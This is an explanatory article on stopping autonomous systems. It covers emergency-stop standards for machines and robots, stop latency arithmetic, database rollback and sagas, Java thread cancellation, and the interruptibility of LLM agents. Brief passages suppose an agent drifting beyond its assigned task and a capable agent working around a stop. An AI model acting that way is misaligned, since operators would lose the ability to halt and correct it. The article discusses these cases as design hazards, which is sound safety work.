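# How autonomous systems are interrupted, aborted and rolled back

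## What it takes to stop a system that acts on its own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include industrial robots, trading programs, driverless cars and the software agents that companies now build on large language models. The operator of such a system needs a way to stop it before it finishes, and often a way to reverse what it has already done. Lawmakers took up the problem long before computers existed. In 1893 the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains, as the law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The European Union's AI Act now requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

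Perez objects to the image of a stop button because it reduces stopping a machine to a single act. A stop takes time, may need several people, and can leave unfinished work behind.

### The terms

An *interrupt* is a signal that makes a running system pause or stop before it has finished its task. For example, someone might pause a washing machine to add a forgotten shirt, then let the wash continue. To *abort* a task is to end it with no intention of resuming it, as when someone cancels a print job after seeing a mistake on the first page. To *disengage* a system is to end automatic control and hand over to a person or a simpler controller. When a driver touches the brake pedal, cruise control disengages and the car keeps moving, but the driver now controls its speed.

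*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier recorded state. It requires a saved copy of that state, called a *checkpoint*. For example, you can restore yesterday's version of a document only if someone saved it. Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the recorded state, so restoring the document will not retrieve a copy that its author has already emailed to a colleague.

A *kill switch* halts a whole system, account or fleet at once from outside. For example, the main switch in a household fuse box cuts power to every appliance, whatever each one is doing. A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm, such as when a lift is stopped at a floor with its doors open.

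*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as interruptible if its operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and if the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

### Language-model agents and tool calls

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it produces only text. An *LLM agent* is such a model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is complete or something ends the loop. It acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to outside software to do something, such as run a command or send an email. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) notes that agents already send email, change databases, deploy code and authorise payments.

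Perez points out that when a user asks a model to send an email, the model only emits a request. A conventional program with access to the email account then sends the email. An operator can therefore halt the agent, whatever the model produces, by revoking the program's password, closing the account or cutting the connection. Casper and colleagues likewise advise developers to put shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. A stop order typed into the conversation depends on the model, which processes it as more text.

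### Four steps from fault to standstill

To end a fault's effects, someone or something has to notice the fault, decide to stop the system, deliver the command, and wait for it to take effect. The total delay runs from the start of the fault, which may be well before anyone tries to stop the system.

A hazard is much harder to notice in an agent that drifts than on an escalator, where it is in plain view. Perez describes an assistant that moves beyond its assigned task one reasonable step at a time. No single log entry would alarm a reader, and the fault shows only in the whole sequence.

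Someone must have the authority to stop the system, or a rule must trigger the stop automatically. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account on the system and so cannot order a stop. People who have the authority don't always use it. Pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach and try again, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

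A stop signal arrives almost instantly when a wire connects the button to the motor. It takes longer on a railway, because a passenger's alarm must first reach the driver, and controllers must then account for the trains behind. A stop command to a software agent may have to cross a network and reach several programs on different machines.

After a stop command arrives, a saw blade still coasts, a train still needs its braking distance, and a program may still work through the items it has already queued. An *in-flight action* is one that the system has issued but not finished when the command arrives. Some of these actions can still be stopped. Khan sets the limit at the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. An email reaches that point when it is handed off for delivery.

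Stopping a computation and stopping its effects are separate tasks, and the second can come first. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe that when a server aborts an agent's run, buffered output and outstanding work can still affect the application. Their system, built at NVIDIA, first withdraws the old run's permission to publish anything, then limits how long its remaining work can continue. That work can then run briefly without changing anything outside.

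### Counting what happens in the meantime

The time from the start of a fault to the moment its effects cease is the *stop latency*, the sum of the four delays. Multiplied by the speed at which the system acts, it gives the number of actions that still go through:

further actions = action rate × (notice time + decision time + transmission time + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent that sends 2 emails a second starts sending the wrong ones. Its operator needs 20 seconds to notice and 30 seconds to decide whether to stop it. The stop command takes 1 second to arrive, and the agent then takes 10 seconds to finish its current batch.

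| Step | Time | Emails sent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 20 s | 40 |
| Deciding to stop | 30 s | 60 |
| Transmitting the command | 1 s | 2 |
| Finishing the batch | 10 s | 20 |
| Total | 61 s | 122 |

So 122 more emails go out, and nobody can recall them. A faster connection would prevent at most 2 of them, the number attributable to transmission. If the operator instead withdrew the program's access to the mail account, the rest of the batch would fail and the total would fall to 102. The large savings are in the first two rows. A monitor that noticed the fault in 2 seconds and stopped the agent without asking anyone would cut the latency to 13 seconds and the count to 26, but it would also make some stops that a person would have judged needless.

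Lowering the action rate, by contrast, limits the damage before anyone notices a problem. If the agent sent one email every ten seconds, the same slow operator would let through about 6. But the agent would also be slow when nothing is wrong.

Safety engineers use the same arithmetic to place guards on machines. A light curtain is a screen of light beams in front of a press, and the press stops when a hand breaks a beam. The curtain must stand far enough away that the press has stopped by the time the hand arrives. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, gives the distance as

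distance = hand speed × (machine stop time + control response + sensor response + brake allowance) + penetration allowance

with a hand speed of 63 inches per second. If the delays add up to 0.3 seconds, the hand travels 18.9 inches, and the curtain must stand at least that far off, plus the allowance for how deep a hand can reach into the beams before the sensor detects it. This formula has no term for a decision, because the sensor triggers the stop directly. OSHA also tells users to measure the machine's stop time with an instrument.

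Carmakers work out how much time a stop may take. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines the *fault tolerant time interval* as the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. Engineers can record when a fault occurred, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) finds that in current practice they use subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. If one wrong email counts as harm, the email agent's interval is half a second at most, which is too short for a human operator to notice, decide and act. Only a check before sending would prevent the first wrong email.

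The email formula counts actions without weighing the harm each one does, and it assumes they happen at a constant rate. An agent that deletes the only copy of a photo archive may do all its damage in a single tool call, and then the latency hardly matters.

### Five ways a stop fails

A stop can come too late, catch a task halfway, leave irreversible effects, be incomplete, or do harm in itself.

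The formula measures the first of these. Perez describes a hypothetical agent that liquidates an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The extreme case is a stop that nobody orders.

Stopping a task quickly can cause problems when the task has several steps. Suppose an agent is moving money between two accounts, and the stop arrives after the withdrawal but before the deposit. The result is a *partial action*, a task that stopped after only some of its steps had taken effect, and the money is now in neither account. A stop two seconds earlier or later would have done less damage, which is one reason a designer might let a program finish its current batch. Resuming the task does not always fix the problem, because some agent software restarts an interrupted step from its beginning, as Khan explains, so whatever the step did before the pause can happen twice.

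An *irreversible effect* is a change that no later action can fully undo. A stop may work perfectly and still leave one behind, as with the 122 emails. The only option then is to offset the effect with a new action, such as refunding a payment. Engineers call this compensation.

Stopping one part of a system can leave other parts running. Agent software often works on several branches of a task at once, and Khan notes that pausing one branch does not necessarily pause the others. Tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent may also be carried out after the program that issued them has stopped. Perez adds that the developer of the model, the company that deploys it and the operator of the computers can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it. A sufficiently capable agent might also work around the stop, which no train or chemical reactor can do. For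 this reason, Casper and colleagues make it a condition of interruptibility that the agent cannot tamper with the controls.

The fifth failure is a stop that injures someone or breaks something. An escalator that stops abruptly can throw its riders, so it slows down gradually for ordinary stops. A chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reacting material while it runs properly, and an abrupt stop can release them, so its operators have to shut it down in a fixed order.

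STPA, a hazard analysis method taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more general list of ways a command can be unsafe, and applies it to every command in a system, whether to start something or to stop it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) classifies a command as unsafe if its absence causes a hazard, if giving it causes one, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. A stop can also end too soon, since an operator may restart an agent while the original fault is still there. However, the STPA list concerns the command, and three of the five failures appear only in the state of the system afterward. A correct, well-timed stop can still leave a half-finished transfer, an email that can't be recalled or a branch that keeps running.

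### Why "off" is safe for a saw and not for an aircraft

Whether a stop does harm depends on the state it leaves the system in. A bench saw is safe when it is off, because the blade slows to a stop without power and can stay that way indefinitely. Designers still have to choose how to stop it, and machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

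Cutting the power does not make an aircraft in flight safe, because it is still high up and moving fast. Its safe state is on the ground, and the pilot needs working controls to get it there. In the handbook for the Cessna 172S, a small single-engine airplane, the guidance for an engine failure is that "the most important task is to continue flying the airplane". In a forced landing, the pilot must leave the master, avionics and standby battery switches on until a landing is assured. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests LLM agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, makes that instruction a safety constraint, which an agent violates if it shuts off the electrical system too early.

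Engineers define a safe state by its level of risk rather than by whether the system is off. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk, so some risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 treats "system off" as one operating mode, alongside "system active" and "degraded operation". The taxonomy paper cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who adds that a safe state belongs to the controlled object and not to the computer that controls it. An aircraft may therefore be unsafe even when its autopilot is silent. By the same reasoning, a halted LLM agent may leave a database in a dangerous condition.

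Stolte and colleagues classify systems by what they do after a given fault. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a safe state, as the saw does. A fail-degraded system keeps working below its normal performance, like a car engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A fail-operational system keeps its full performance. A fail-unsafe system cannot maintain a safe state.

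Whether a system is called fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational can depend on where the engineer draws its boundary. In one example, two electric motors steer a car whose steering wheel has no mechanical link to the road wheels. One motor develops a fault and switches itself off, so that motor is fail-safe. If the second motor can supply all the steering force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it cannot supply even that, the car is no longer safe, even though the faulty motor shut down as designed.

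## Emergency stops on machines and industrial robots

The designer of a machine has to decide what happens to its power when it stops. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three options, called stop categories.

| Category | Power while stopping | Power at standstill | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
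| 0 | Off | Off | Yes |
| 1 | On | Off | Yes |
| 2 | On | On | No |

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, in which engineers from component makers answer a reader's question, compares a category 0 stop to pulling the plug and waiting for the machine to come to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine and lose power only once it stands still. Category 2 is the ordinary production stop, after which the machine can start again at any moment.

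A category 2 stop cannot be used for emergencies because it leaves the motors powered, and the machine can restart without further human action. Only the controller keeps the machine still, and a faulty controller may be the reason someone pressed the button.

A heavy drum or flywheel can keep spinning for a long time after a category 0 stop cuts its power. Control Design's engineers recommend category 1 for such machines, because a powered brake stops them sooner. According to the *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, a category 1 stop uses the robot's own motors to brake and removes their power after about one second. This braking depends on motors and electronics that may be faulty, so a designer has to weigh the risk of brake failure against the risk of a slower stop for each machine.

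Cutting the power can also release whatever the power was holding. A magnetic chuck grips a workpiece with an electromagnet. If the chuck switches off along with the motor, the workpiece can fly off or fall. In a hydraulic machine, closing the fluid supply can leave fluid under pressure in a cylinder. An emergency stop may therefore have to leave some equipment running.

### What the button must do

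The International Organization for Standardization's emergency stop standard, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing a fire.

ISO 13850 also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the consequences, which shortens the decision step of the stop latency. The designer must therefore ensure in advance that the machine stops without creating new hazards and without further help. This may require a fixed shutdown sequence or a chosen rate of braking. Each button normally stops the whole machine, but a designer can divide a production line into sections if stopping all of it at once would be dangerous.

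Once someone has pressed the button, no start command may work until a person resets it by hand. The reset must not start the machine, which takes a separate command. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, introduced requirements for a manual reset and a mechanical latch that holds the button down. It allowed a reset only where someone had triggered the stop, and required a separate reset for each button pressed. A worker who stopped a line from the far end could therefore rely on nobody releasing that button from the control room.

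ISO 13850 classifies the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it in place of guards. A person has to press the button, and if that takes one second, a robot arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before it begins to stop. A fence keeps workers out of the arm's path, and a light curtain triggers a stop automatically. The button is for emergencies that these safeguards fail to prevent.

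### Circuits that stop the machine when they break

Engineers wire an emergency stop so that the machine runs only while current flows through the button's contacts. That current keeps power flowing to the motor by closing a contactor, an electrically operated switch. Pressing the button opens the contacts and cuts the current, so a spring pulls the contactor open and the motor loses power. A cut wire or a loose terminal also interrupts the current and stops the machine.

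If pressing the emergency stop button sent a current to stop the machine, a broken wire would disable the button, and nobody would notice until an emergency. The safer wiring stops the machine whenever the current is interrupted, but a loose terminal can then halt production when nothing dangerous has happened.

Some faults can keep current flowing after someone presses the emergency stop button. Heat can weld a contactor's contacts together, and two damaged wires can touch and bypass the button. Designers therefore duplicate the circuit. In an example from Control Design, two contactors can each isolate the motor, so one still cuts the power if the other sticks. A relay monitors both contactors, which is essential because the first failure could otherwise go unnoticed until the second contactor failed too.

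The button itself can also stick. The 2006 edition of the ISO standard required "direct opening action", which means that pressing the button pushes the contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring that might be too weak to separate them. It also required that the stop command take priority over the latch that holds it if the device breaks. Control Design's engineers add that a touchscreen button does not qualify as an emergency stop.

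### How far away a safeguard must be

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, gives the required distance between a hazard and the detection zone of a sensor, such as a light curtain or a camera. According to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with a standards expert at the sensor maker, the standard goes back to a European one from 1998. The 2010 edition used the formula

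S = K × T + C

which has the same form as OSHA's formula for light curtains. S is the distance, K the approach speed, T the total stopping time and C the penetration allowance. The 2024 edition replaces C with two terms:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> is the distance a hand or arm can reach over, under or through the detection zone without triggering the sensor. Z covers errors that depend on the application, such as uncertainty about a person's position.

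Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the approach speed K as 2,000 millimetres per second for a moving arm and 1,600 for a walking person. The total time T is the sum of the response time of the sensor and controls, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T must do so ten times and use the longest result.

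In a robot cell with no fence, a ceiling camera can watch a cylindrical zone around the robot. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, calculates the distances for such a cell using a total stopping time, T, of 0.3 seconds. This example uses 0.4 seconds and keeps the other assumptions. A person walking at 1,600 millimetres per second covers 640 millimetres in that time.

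The rest depends on the smallest object that the camera can reliably detect. If it can detect an object 55 millimetres wide, it will typically notice an upper arm, so only a forearm and hand can get through undetected. The standard's formula for sensors in this range then gives

D<sub>DS</sub> = 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 mm

A camera that can only detect objects at least 70 millimetres wide may miss the whole arm, so D<sub>DS</sub> rises to 850 millimetres. In DGUV's example, Z is 50 millimetres for position error plus the width of the smallest detectable object.

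| Smallest detectable object | K × T | D<sub>DS</sub> | Z | Distance S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 640 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 1,133 mm |
| 70 mm | 640 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,610 mm |
| 200 mm | 640 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,740 mm |

The designer measures S outward from the edge of the space the robot can reach. Replacing the 70-millimetre camera with the 55-millimetre one brings the boundary 477 millimetres closer. The designer would have to cut the stopping time from 0.4 seconds to about 0.1 to achieve the same reduction.

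If the machine itself can move toward the person, the 2024 edition adds the distance it travels before it stops. Suppose a mobile robot is moving at 1 metre per second, its controls need 0.1 seconds to respond, and it then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. It travels 100 millimetres before braking and 150 while braking, so S grows by 250 millimetres.

These distances assume that people walk. ISO 13855 does not cover people who run, jump or fall toward a machine, or anyone under 14. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1,600 millimetres in the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to stop, so even with the 1,610-millimetre boundary, their outstretched arm would reach the robot while it was still moving.

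### Robot stops in the 2025 standard

ISO published a new edition of its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics*, covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell and the task. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20, including limits on the robot's stopping time and distance. A separation distance based on a 0.4-second stop is too short if a heavier load makes the robot take 0.6 seconds.

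The standard distinguishes three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, while a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop. A normal stop is for routine occasions such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, explains that a normal stop should stop the robot safely, for example without dropping its load. Having a normal stop should also give workers less reason to use the emergency stop routinely.

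Each safety function now has a default performance level (PL), a grade for how reliably the control system must carry it out. The default is PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop. PL c permits up to about three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and PL d no more than about one. The protective stop, which is automatic, therefore has to be more reliable than the emergency stop button, which is consistent with the button's role as a backup. The old edition required PL d for safety functions in general. Designers can depart from the new defaults if they do a more extensive risk assessment.

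A programmer teaching a robot a new movement may have to stand inside the fence, where the usual safeguards offer little protection. The programmer holds a pendant, a portable control panel with a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position. It stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. When a fully squeezed switch is released, it passes back through the middle position without restarting the robot.

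The reduced-speed function limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. If the programmer takes half a second to react, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres in that time. At 2 metres per second, it would move 1 metre.

### Working next to a moving robot

Manufacturers sell small, light arms as "collaborative robots", but ISO 10218-1 no longer uses the term, because engineers can validate only a complete application as collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless while carrying a sponge could seriously injure someone while carrying a knife.

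The new edition describes three ways for people and robots to share a space. With hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot adjusts its speed or path to keep a required distance from people, which depends on how quickly it can stop. Power and force limiting permits contact but limits how hard the robot may press or strike.

IBF Solutions distinguishes contacts in which the robot pushes a body part aside from those in which it clamps one. Stopping the robot ends the danger from a push, because the person can move away, but it may leave a clamped hand trapped. This is one reason an emergency stop must not disable the means of freeing people. ISO 10218-1 also has requirements for moving a robot's joints without drive power.

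### Defeated safeguards and unexpected restarts

An interlock is a switch that stops a machine when someone opens a gate or guard. A worker can defeat it by fitting a spare key or magnet that makes the gate appear closed. The machine then keeps running with the gate open. The wiring described above gives no protection because the circuit is intact.

People are more likely to bypass a safeguard when it gets in the way of their work. DGUV had volunteers do assembly work beside a simulated robot and turntable in virtual reality. Cautious volunteers stayed well clear of the detection zone. Others looked for efficient routes and accepted triggering an occasional stop if it reduced their output only slightly. Nobody could get hurt in the simulation, so people might be more careful beside a real robot, but the result supports DGUV's advice to fit the detection zone closely to the hazard. A zone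 that extends into a natural walking path causes needless stops, and each one gives workers a reason to bypass the system.

A machine can also restart while someone is still inside the fence. Suppose a technician walks through a light curtain, which stops the robot, and then goes behind a cabinet. A colleague outside sees nobody in the cell, resets the safeguard and starts the robot. The light curtain has worked correctly, but it detects people only as they cross its beams. Where a person can get completely inside, ISO 13855 requires additional measures against a reset or restart. If no sensor monitors the interior, the reset control must also be out of reach from inside, so that nobody can operate it by leaning out past the safeguard.

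According to ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. So anyone who climbs into a machine to repair it has to isolate and lock off its energy supply, and release any pressure or raised weight that could still move it.

The standards and guidance describe these failures but do not count the injuries they cause, so they cannot show which failures injure the most people.

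### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A robot arm bolted to the floor usually stays put when its motors lose power, especially if brakes hold its joints, but a two-legged robot falls because it has to adjust its balance constantly. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it.

In a chapter of *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Oitzman, Prather and Little (2025) put the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass is about 80 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases roughly 500 joules, about as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5 metres. A falling robot of average height could strike someone more than a metre and a half away, beyond the reach of its arms, and ISO 13855 excludes such falls from its distance calculations.

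A category 1 stop could work better. The robot would keep its power long enough to kneel or sit down, then switch off, much as a driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition. But getting down takes time, during which the robot is still moving, and it requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If one of those has failed, the robot may fall whichever stop the operator orders. Keeping the robot upright under power would avoid a fall, but that is a category 2 stop, which IEC 60204-1 does not accept for emergencies.

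Existing standards do not cover much of this problem. BSI, the British standards body, argued for a new standard, noting that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot's mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines. Companies were already using such robots by then. An ISO committee has since drafted *Robotics* (ISO/CD 25785-1) for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft has reached committee consultation, and a separate part will cover how companies install and use the robots.

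The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Oitzman, Prather and Little warn that a collapsing humanoid could also trap a toddler, an elderly person or a pet.

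## Undoing and cancelling computer work, 1970s to 2000s

In the 1970s, database engineers found a way to prevent partial actions such as a half-finished bank transfer. They grouped the steps of a task into a *transaction*, in which either all the steps take effect or none do. A transaction that finishes successfully *commits*, which makes its effects permanent. If it fails or someone cancels it, it *aborts*, and the database undoes the transaction's changes. Developers have since extended this idea to LLM agents.

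In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray, a researcher at the computer maker Tandem, estimated that at least one transaction in 100 would fail even with perfect hardware and software, because people enter wrong data or lack authorization. Databases therefore have to cancel work routinely. A database can cancel a transaction on request with the same mechanism it uses to clean up after a crash.

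### How a log undoes unfinished work

The database keeps a log, a file that lists every change with the old and the new value. If a customer moves $100 from account A, which holds $500, to account B, which holds $200, the log lists A's change from $500 to $400 and B's change from $200 to $300.

| Log record | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transfer begins | | |
| 2. Change account A | $500 | $400 |
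| 3. Change account B | $200 | $300 |
| 4. Transfer commits | | |

In *write-ahead logging*, the database must save each log record to disk before it overwrites the stored balance. If the database changed the balance first and lost power before writing the record, account A would hold $400 and nothing would show that it had held $500.

When the database restarts after a crash, it looks for transactions without a commit record and undoes them. If the power failed after record 2, the database restores account A to $500, as if the transfer had never happened. If the power failed after record 4, the database keeps the transfer and uses the log to fill in any new balances that had not reached the disk.

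A second crash can interrupt this recovery, so Gray requires every undo and redo to be safe to repeat. Each page of stored data has a version number, which the recovery program checks so that it can skip any change it has already made.

A transaction is also harder to undo if someone has already used its unfinished results. Suppose B's owner withdraws $250 after the deposit, and then the transfer aborts. Restoring B to its old value of $200 would erase the withdrawal, and the bank would lose $250. The database could cancel the withdrawal too, but that might force it to cancel further transactions. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) calls this chain reaction cascading aborts. Databases usually prevent it by locking each changed record until the transaction commits or aborts.

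If the two accounts are at different banks, both banks' databases must reach the same outcome. In the *two-phase commit* protocol, a coordinator first checks whether each database is ready to commit. Either database can still abort at this stage, which cancels the transfer for both. Once a database has reported that it is ready, it can no longer abort alone and must wait for the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator crashes at that point, the database may have to keep its records locked until the coordinator recovers.

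### Holding back what cannot be undone

Gray calls actions that no one can undo "real" actions, and gives cash dispensers and aircraft wings as examples of devices that perform them. A system can use its log to restore a customer's balance, but not to retrieve banknotes the customer has taken. Gray also cites the myth of Theseus, who followed his string back out of the Labyrinth but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

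Gray's solution delays real actions until the transaction commits. A cash machine's transaction reduces the balance and writes "dispense $100" in the log, but the machine pays out only after the commit. If the transaction aborts, no cash has left the machine. If the computer crashes after the commit, the recovery program finds the instruction in the log and carries it out.

The computer might also crash just after the notes come out, before it has recorded the payment. Gray's scheme gives each delayed action a number so that the system can discard duplicates. This works only if the dispenser keeps its own record of which numbers it has already paid.

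An email program could hold back a whole batch in the same way. If an operator aborted the batch before the commit, no emails would have been sent and no apology would be needed. However, every email would have to wait for the slowest step in the batch. The method fails when a task needs the result of an outside action before it can continue. For example, a travel program cannot find out whether a hotel will accept a booking without sending the request.

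### Sagas: undoing a long task step by step

Gray used travel booking to show the limits of transactions. In 1981 the largest airlines and banks had about 100 transactions running at any instant, each lasting a second or two. Arranging a trip can take days, and a transaction that locked a flight's seat records for that long would block every other customer.

Long transactions also cause more *deadlocks*. In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for a record the other has locked, so the database must abort one of them. Gray reports that the deadlock rate appears to rise with the fourth power of transaction size. Doubling the size of every transaction would produce 16 times as many deadlocks.

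In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which divides a long task into a chain of short transactions. Salem (2009), in *Sagas*, defines it as a sequence T<sub>1</sub>, ..., T<sub>n</sub> in which each transaction T<sub>i</sub> has a compensating transaction C<sub>i</sub> that is responsible for undoing its effects. If every step succeeds, the saga commits. If it fails after j steps have committed, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

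T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, ..., T<sub>j</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>, ..., C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>

Each step of a saga releases its locks as soon as it commits, so the saga doesn't block anyone for long. But other people can also see and act on a step's results before the whole saga has finished.

Suppose a program books a $400 flight and a $300 hotel room, but then cannot book a rental car because none is available. The car booking has aborted, so it needs no compensation. The program cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the airline keeps a $50 fee.

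| Step | Outcome | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, $400 | Committed | Cancel, refund $350 | $50 fee, confirmation email |
| Hotel, $300 | Committed | Cancel, refund $300 | Confirmation email |
| Car | Failed | None | Nothing |

The customer now has no trip and has lost $50. If they have read the confirmation emails, they may already have asked for time off work. The program can send a correction, but it cannot take back the emails. Another traveller may have booked elsewhere after seeing that the hotel was full.

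Compensation therefore guarantees less than rollback. Korth and his co-authors require only that it leave the data in a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist if the original transaction had never run. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop that may already have ordered replacements from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it cancels the order, whether it keeps the customer on the list, and whether it gives a full refund or store credit.

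A program cancelling a booking cannot simply restore the old data, because other people may have changed it since. Suppose a flight had 10 free seats, and the customer's booking reduced them to 9 and another passenger's to 8. Restoring the count to 10 would erase the other passenger's booking, and the airline could sell that seat twice. Adding one seat back for the cancelled booking gives the correct total of 9. Gray saw that additions and subtractions can be undone in any order, but wrote that no one knew how far this would generalise.

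Cancelling everything may also be the wrong response. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, recommends offering a customer a different hotel before cancelling their flights, and letting the customer choose.

### When the compensation fails too

A compensation can fail, for example if the hotel's computer is down when the program tries to cancel the room. Korth and colleagues hold that a compensation must complete once it has begun, since aborting it makes no sense. To help it complete, Microsoft advises developers to record the progress of each compensation so that the program can resume at the step that failed. If repeated attempts fail, the software should alert a person with details of what went wrong. Gray described the same last resort in 1981, which was to send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". Until someone acts on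 the message, the customer may be paying for the hotel room without having a flight there.

An operator can cause the same problem by stopping the booking program. If the stop also halts the compensations, the flight and hotel stay booked. The list of completed steps must therefore be in storage that survives the stop, and something must still be able to run the compensations for those steps.

Ordering the steps better can avoid some compensations. Microsoft recommends leaving irreversible steps until all critical checks have succeeded. If the program had tried to book the car first, it would have found the problem before buying a flight with a cancellation fee.

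### Why retries need idempotent actions

Suppose the hotel receives the cancellation and refunds $300, but its reply gets lost on the network. The booking program cannot determine whether the request or the reply was lost. If it does nothing, the room may still be booked, but if it sends the request again, the hotel may refund the money twice.

Retrying is safe if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Mark booking 8841 as cancelled" is idempotent, but "pay this customer $300" is not. A developer can make the payment safe to repeat by attaching a unique number to it. The hotel's system stores the numbers it has processed, and if one arrives again, it returns the earlier answer without paying again. The booking program must reuse the original number when it retries. If it crashes and creates a new number after restarting,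 the hotel's system will treat the retry as a second payment.

### Why a program should not stop just anywhere

A database can abort a transaction at any moment because its log contains the old values. Ordinary programs usually keep no such log for data in memory. Many programs also run several *threads*, sequences of instructions that work at the same time on shared data. A thread locks the data while changing it so no other thread sees it half changed.

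The Java programming language once had a command, Thread.stop, that let one thread kill another. OpenJDK's official explanation for withdrawing it, *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), calls the command "inherently unsafe" because the stopped thread released all its locks. If that thread had subtracted $100 from one balance in memory but not yet added it to another, other threads could read and use the wrong figures. The command gave no warning of the damage, which might appear only hours or days later.

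In theory a programmer could have written code to catch the stop and repair the data. But the stop could arrive at almost any instruction, so the programmer would have had to plan for an interruption at every point where the thread held a lock. A second stop could arrive during the repair. OpenJDK's developers concluded that writing such code "just isn't practical".

Pausing a thread by force with Thread.suspend caused the opposite problem, because the paused thread kept its locks. If another thread needed one of those locks before it could resume the paused thread, both would wait forever. OpenJDK notes that such programs typically appear frozen.

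Java's recommended replacement is *cooperative cancellation*. One thread sets a variable to request a stop, and the other checks the variable regularly and exits in an orderly way. The programmer places the checks where the shared data is consistent, for example after both balances have changed. This resembles a category 1 stop, in which a machine brakes under control before losing power.

A thread that stops only when it checks for a cancellation request can take up to the time between two checks to stop. If it checks after each file and a file takes 2 seconds to process, stopping can take 2 seconds, and a single very large file could make it take minutes. More frequent checks shorten the delay, but the programmer has to find more points at which stopping is safe.

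A thread waiting for something, such as user input, cannot check the variable. Java's Thread.interrupt can wake it from many kinds of wait. Code that receives the interrupt but is not ready to handle it must pass it on, or the request to stop may be lost. Some waits do not respond to an interrupt. If the thread is waiting on a network connection, closing the connection can help, but OpenJDK's developers know of no technique that works in every case. They add that Thread.stop would not have ended these waits either.

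The operator can still end the whole program, which discards its memory, including any damaged data, but may leave half-written files on the disk. Java's developers advised against Thread.stop from 1998, disabled it in version 20 and removed it in version 26, according to OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes*.

### Undo for system operators

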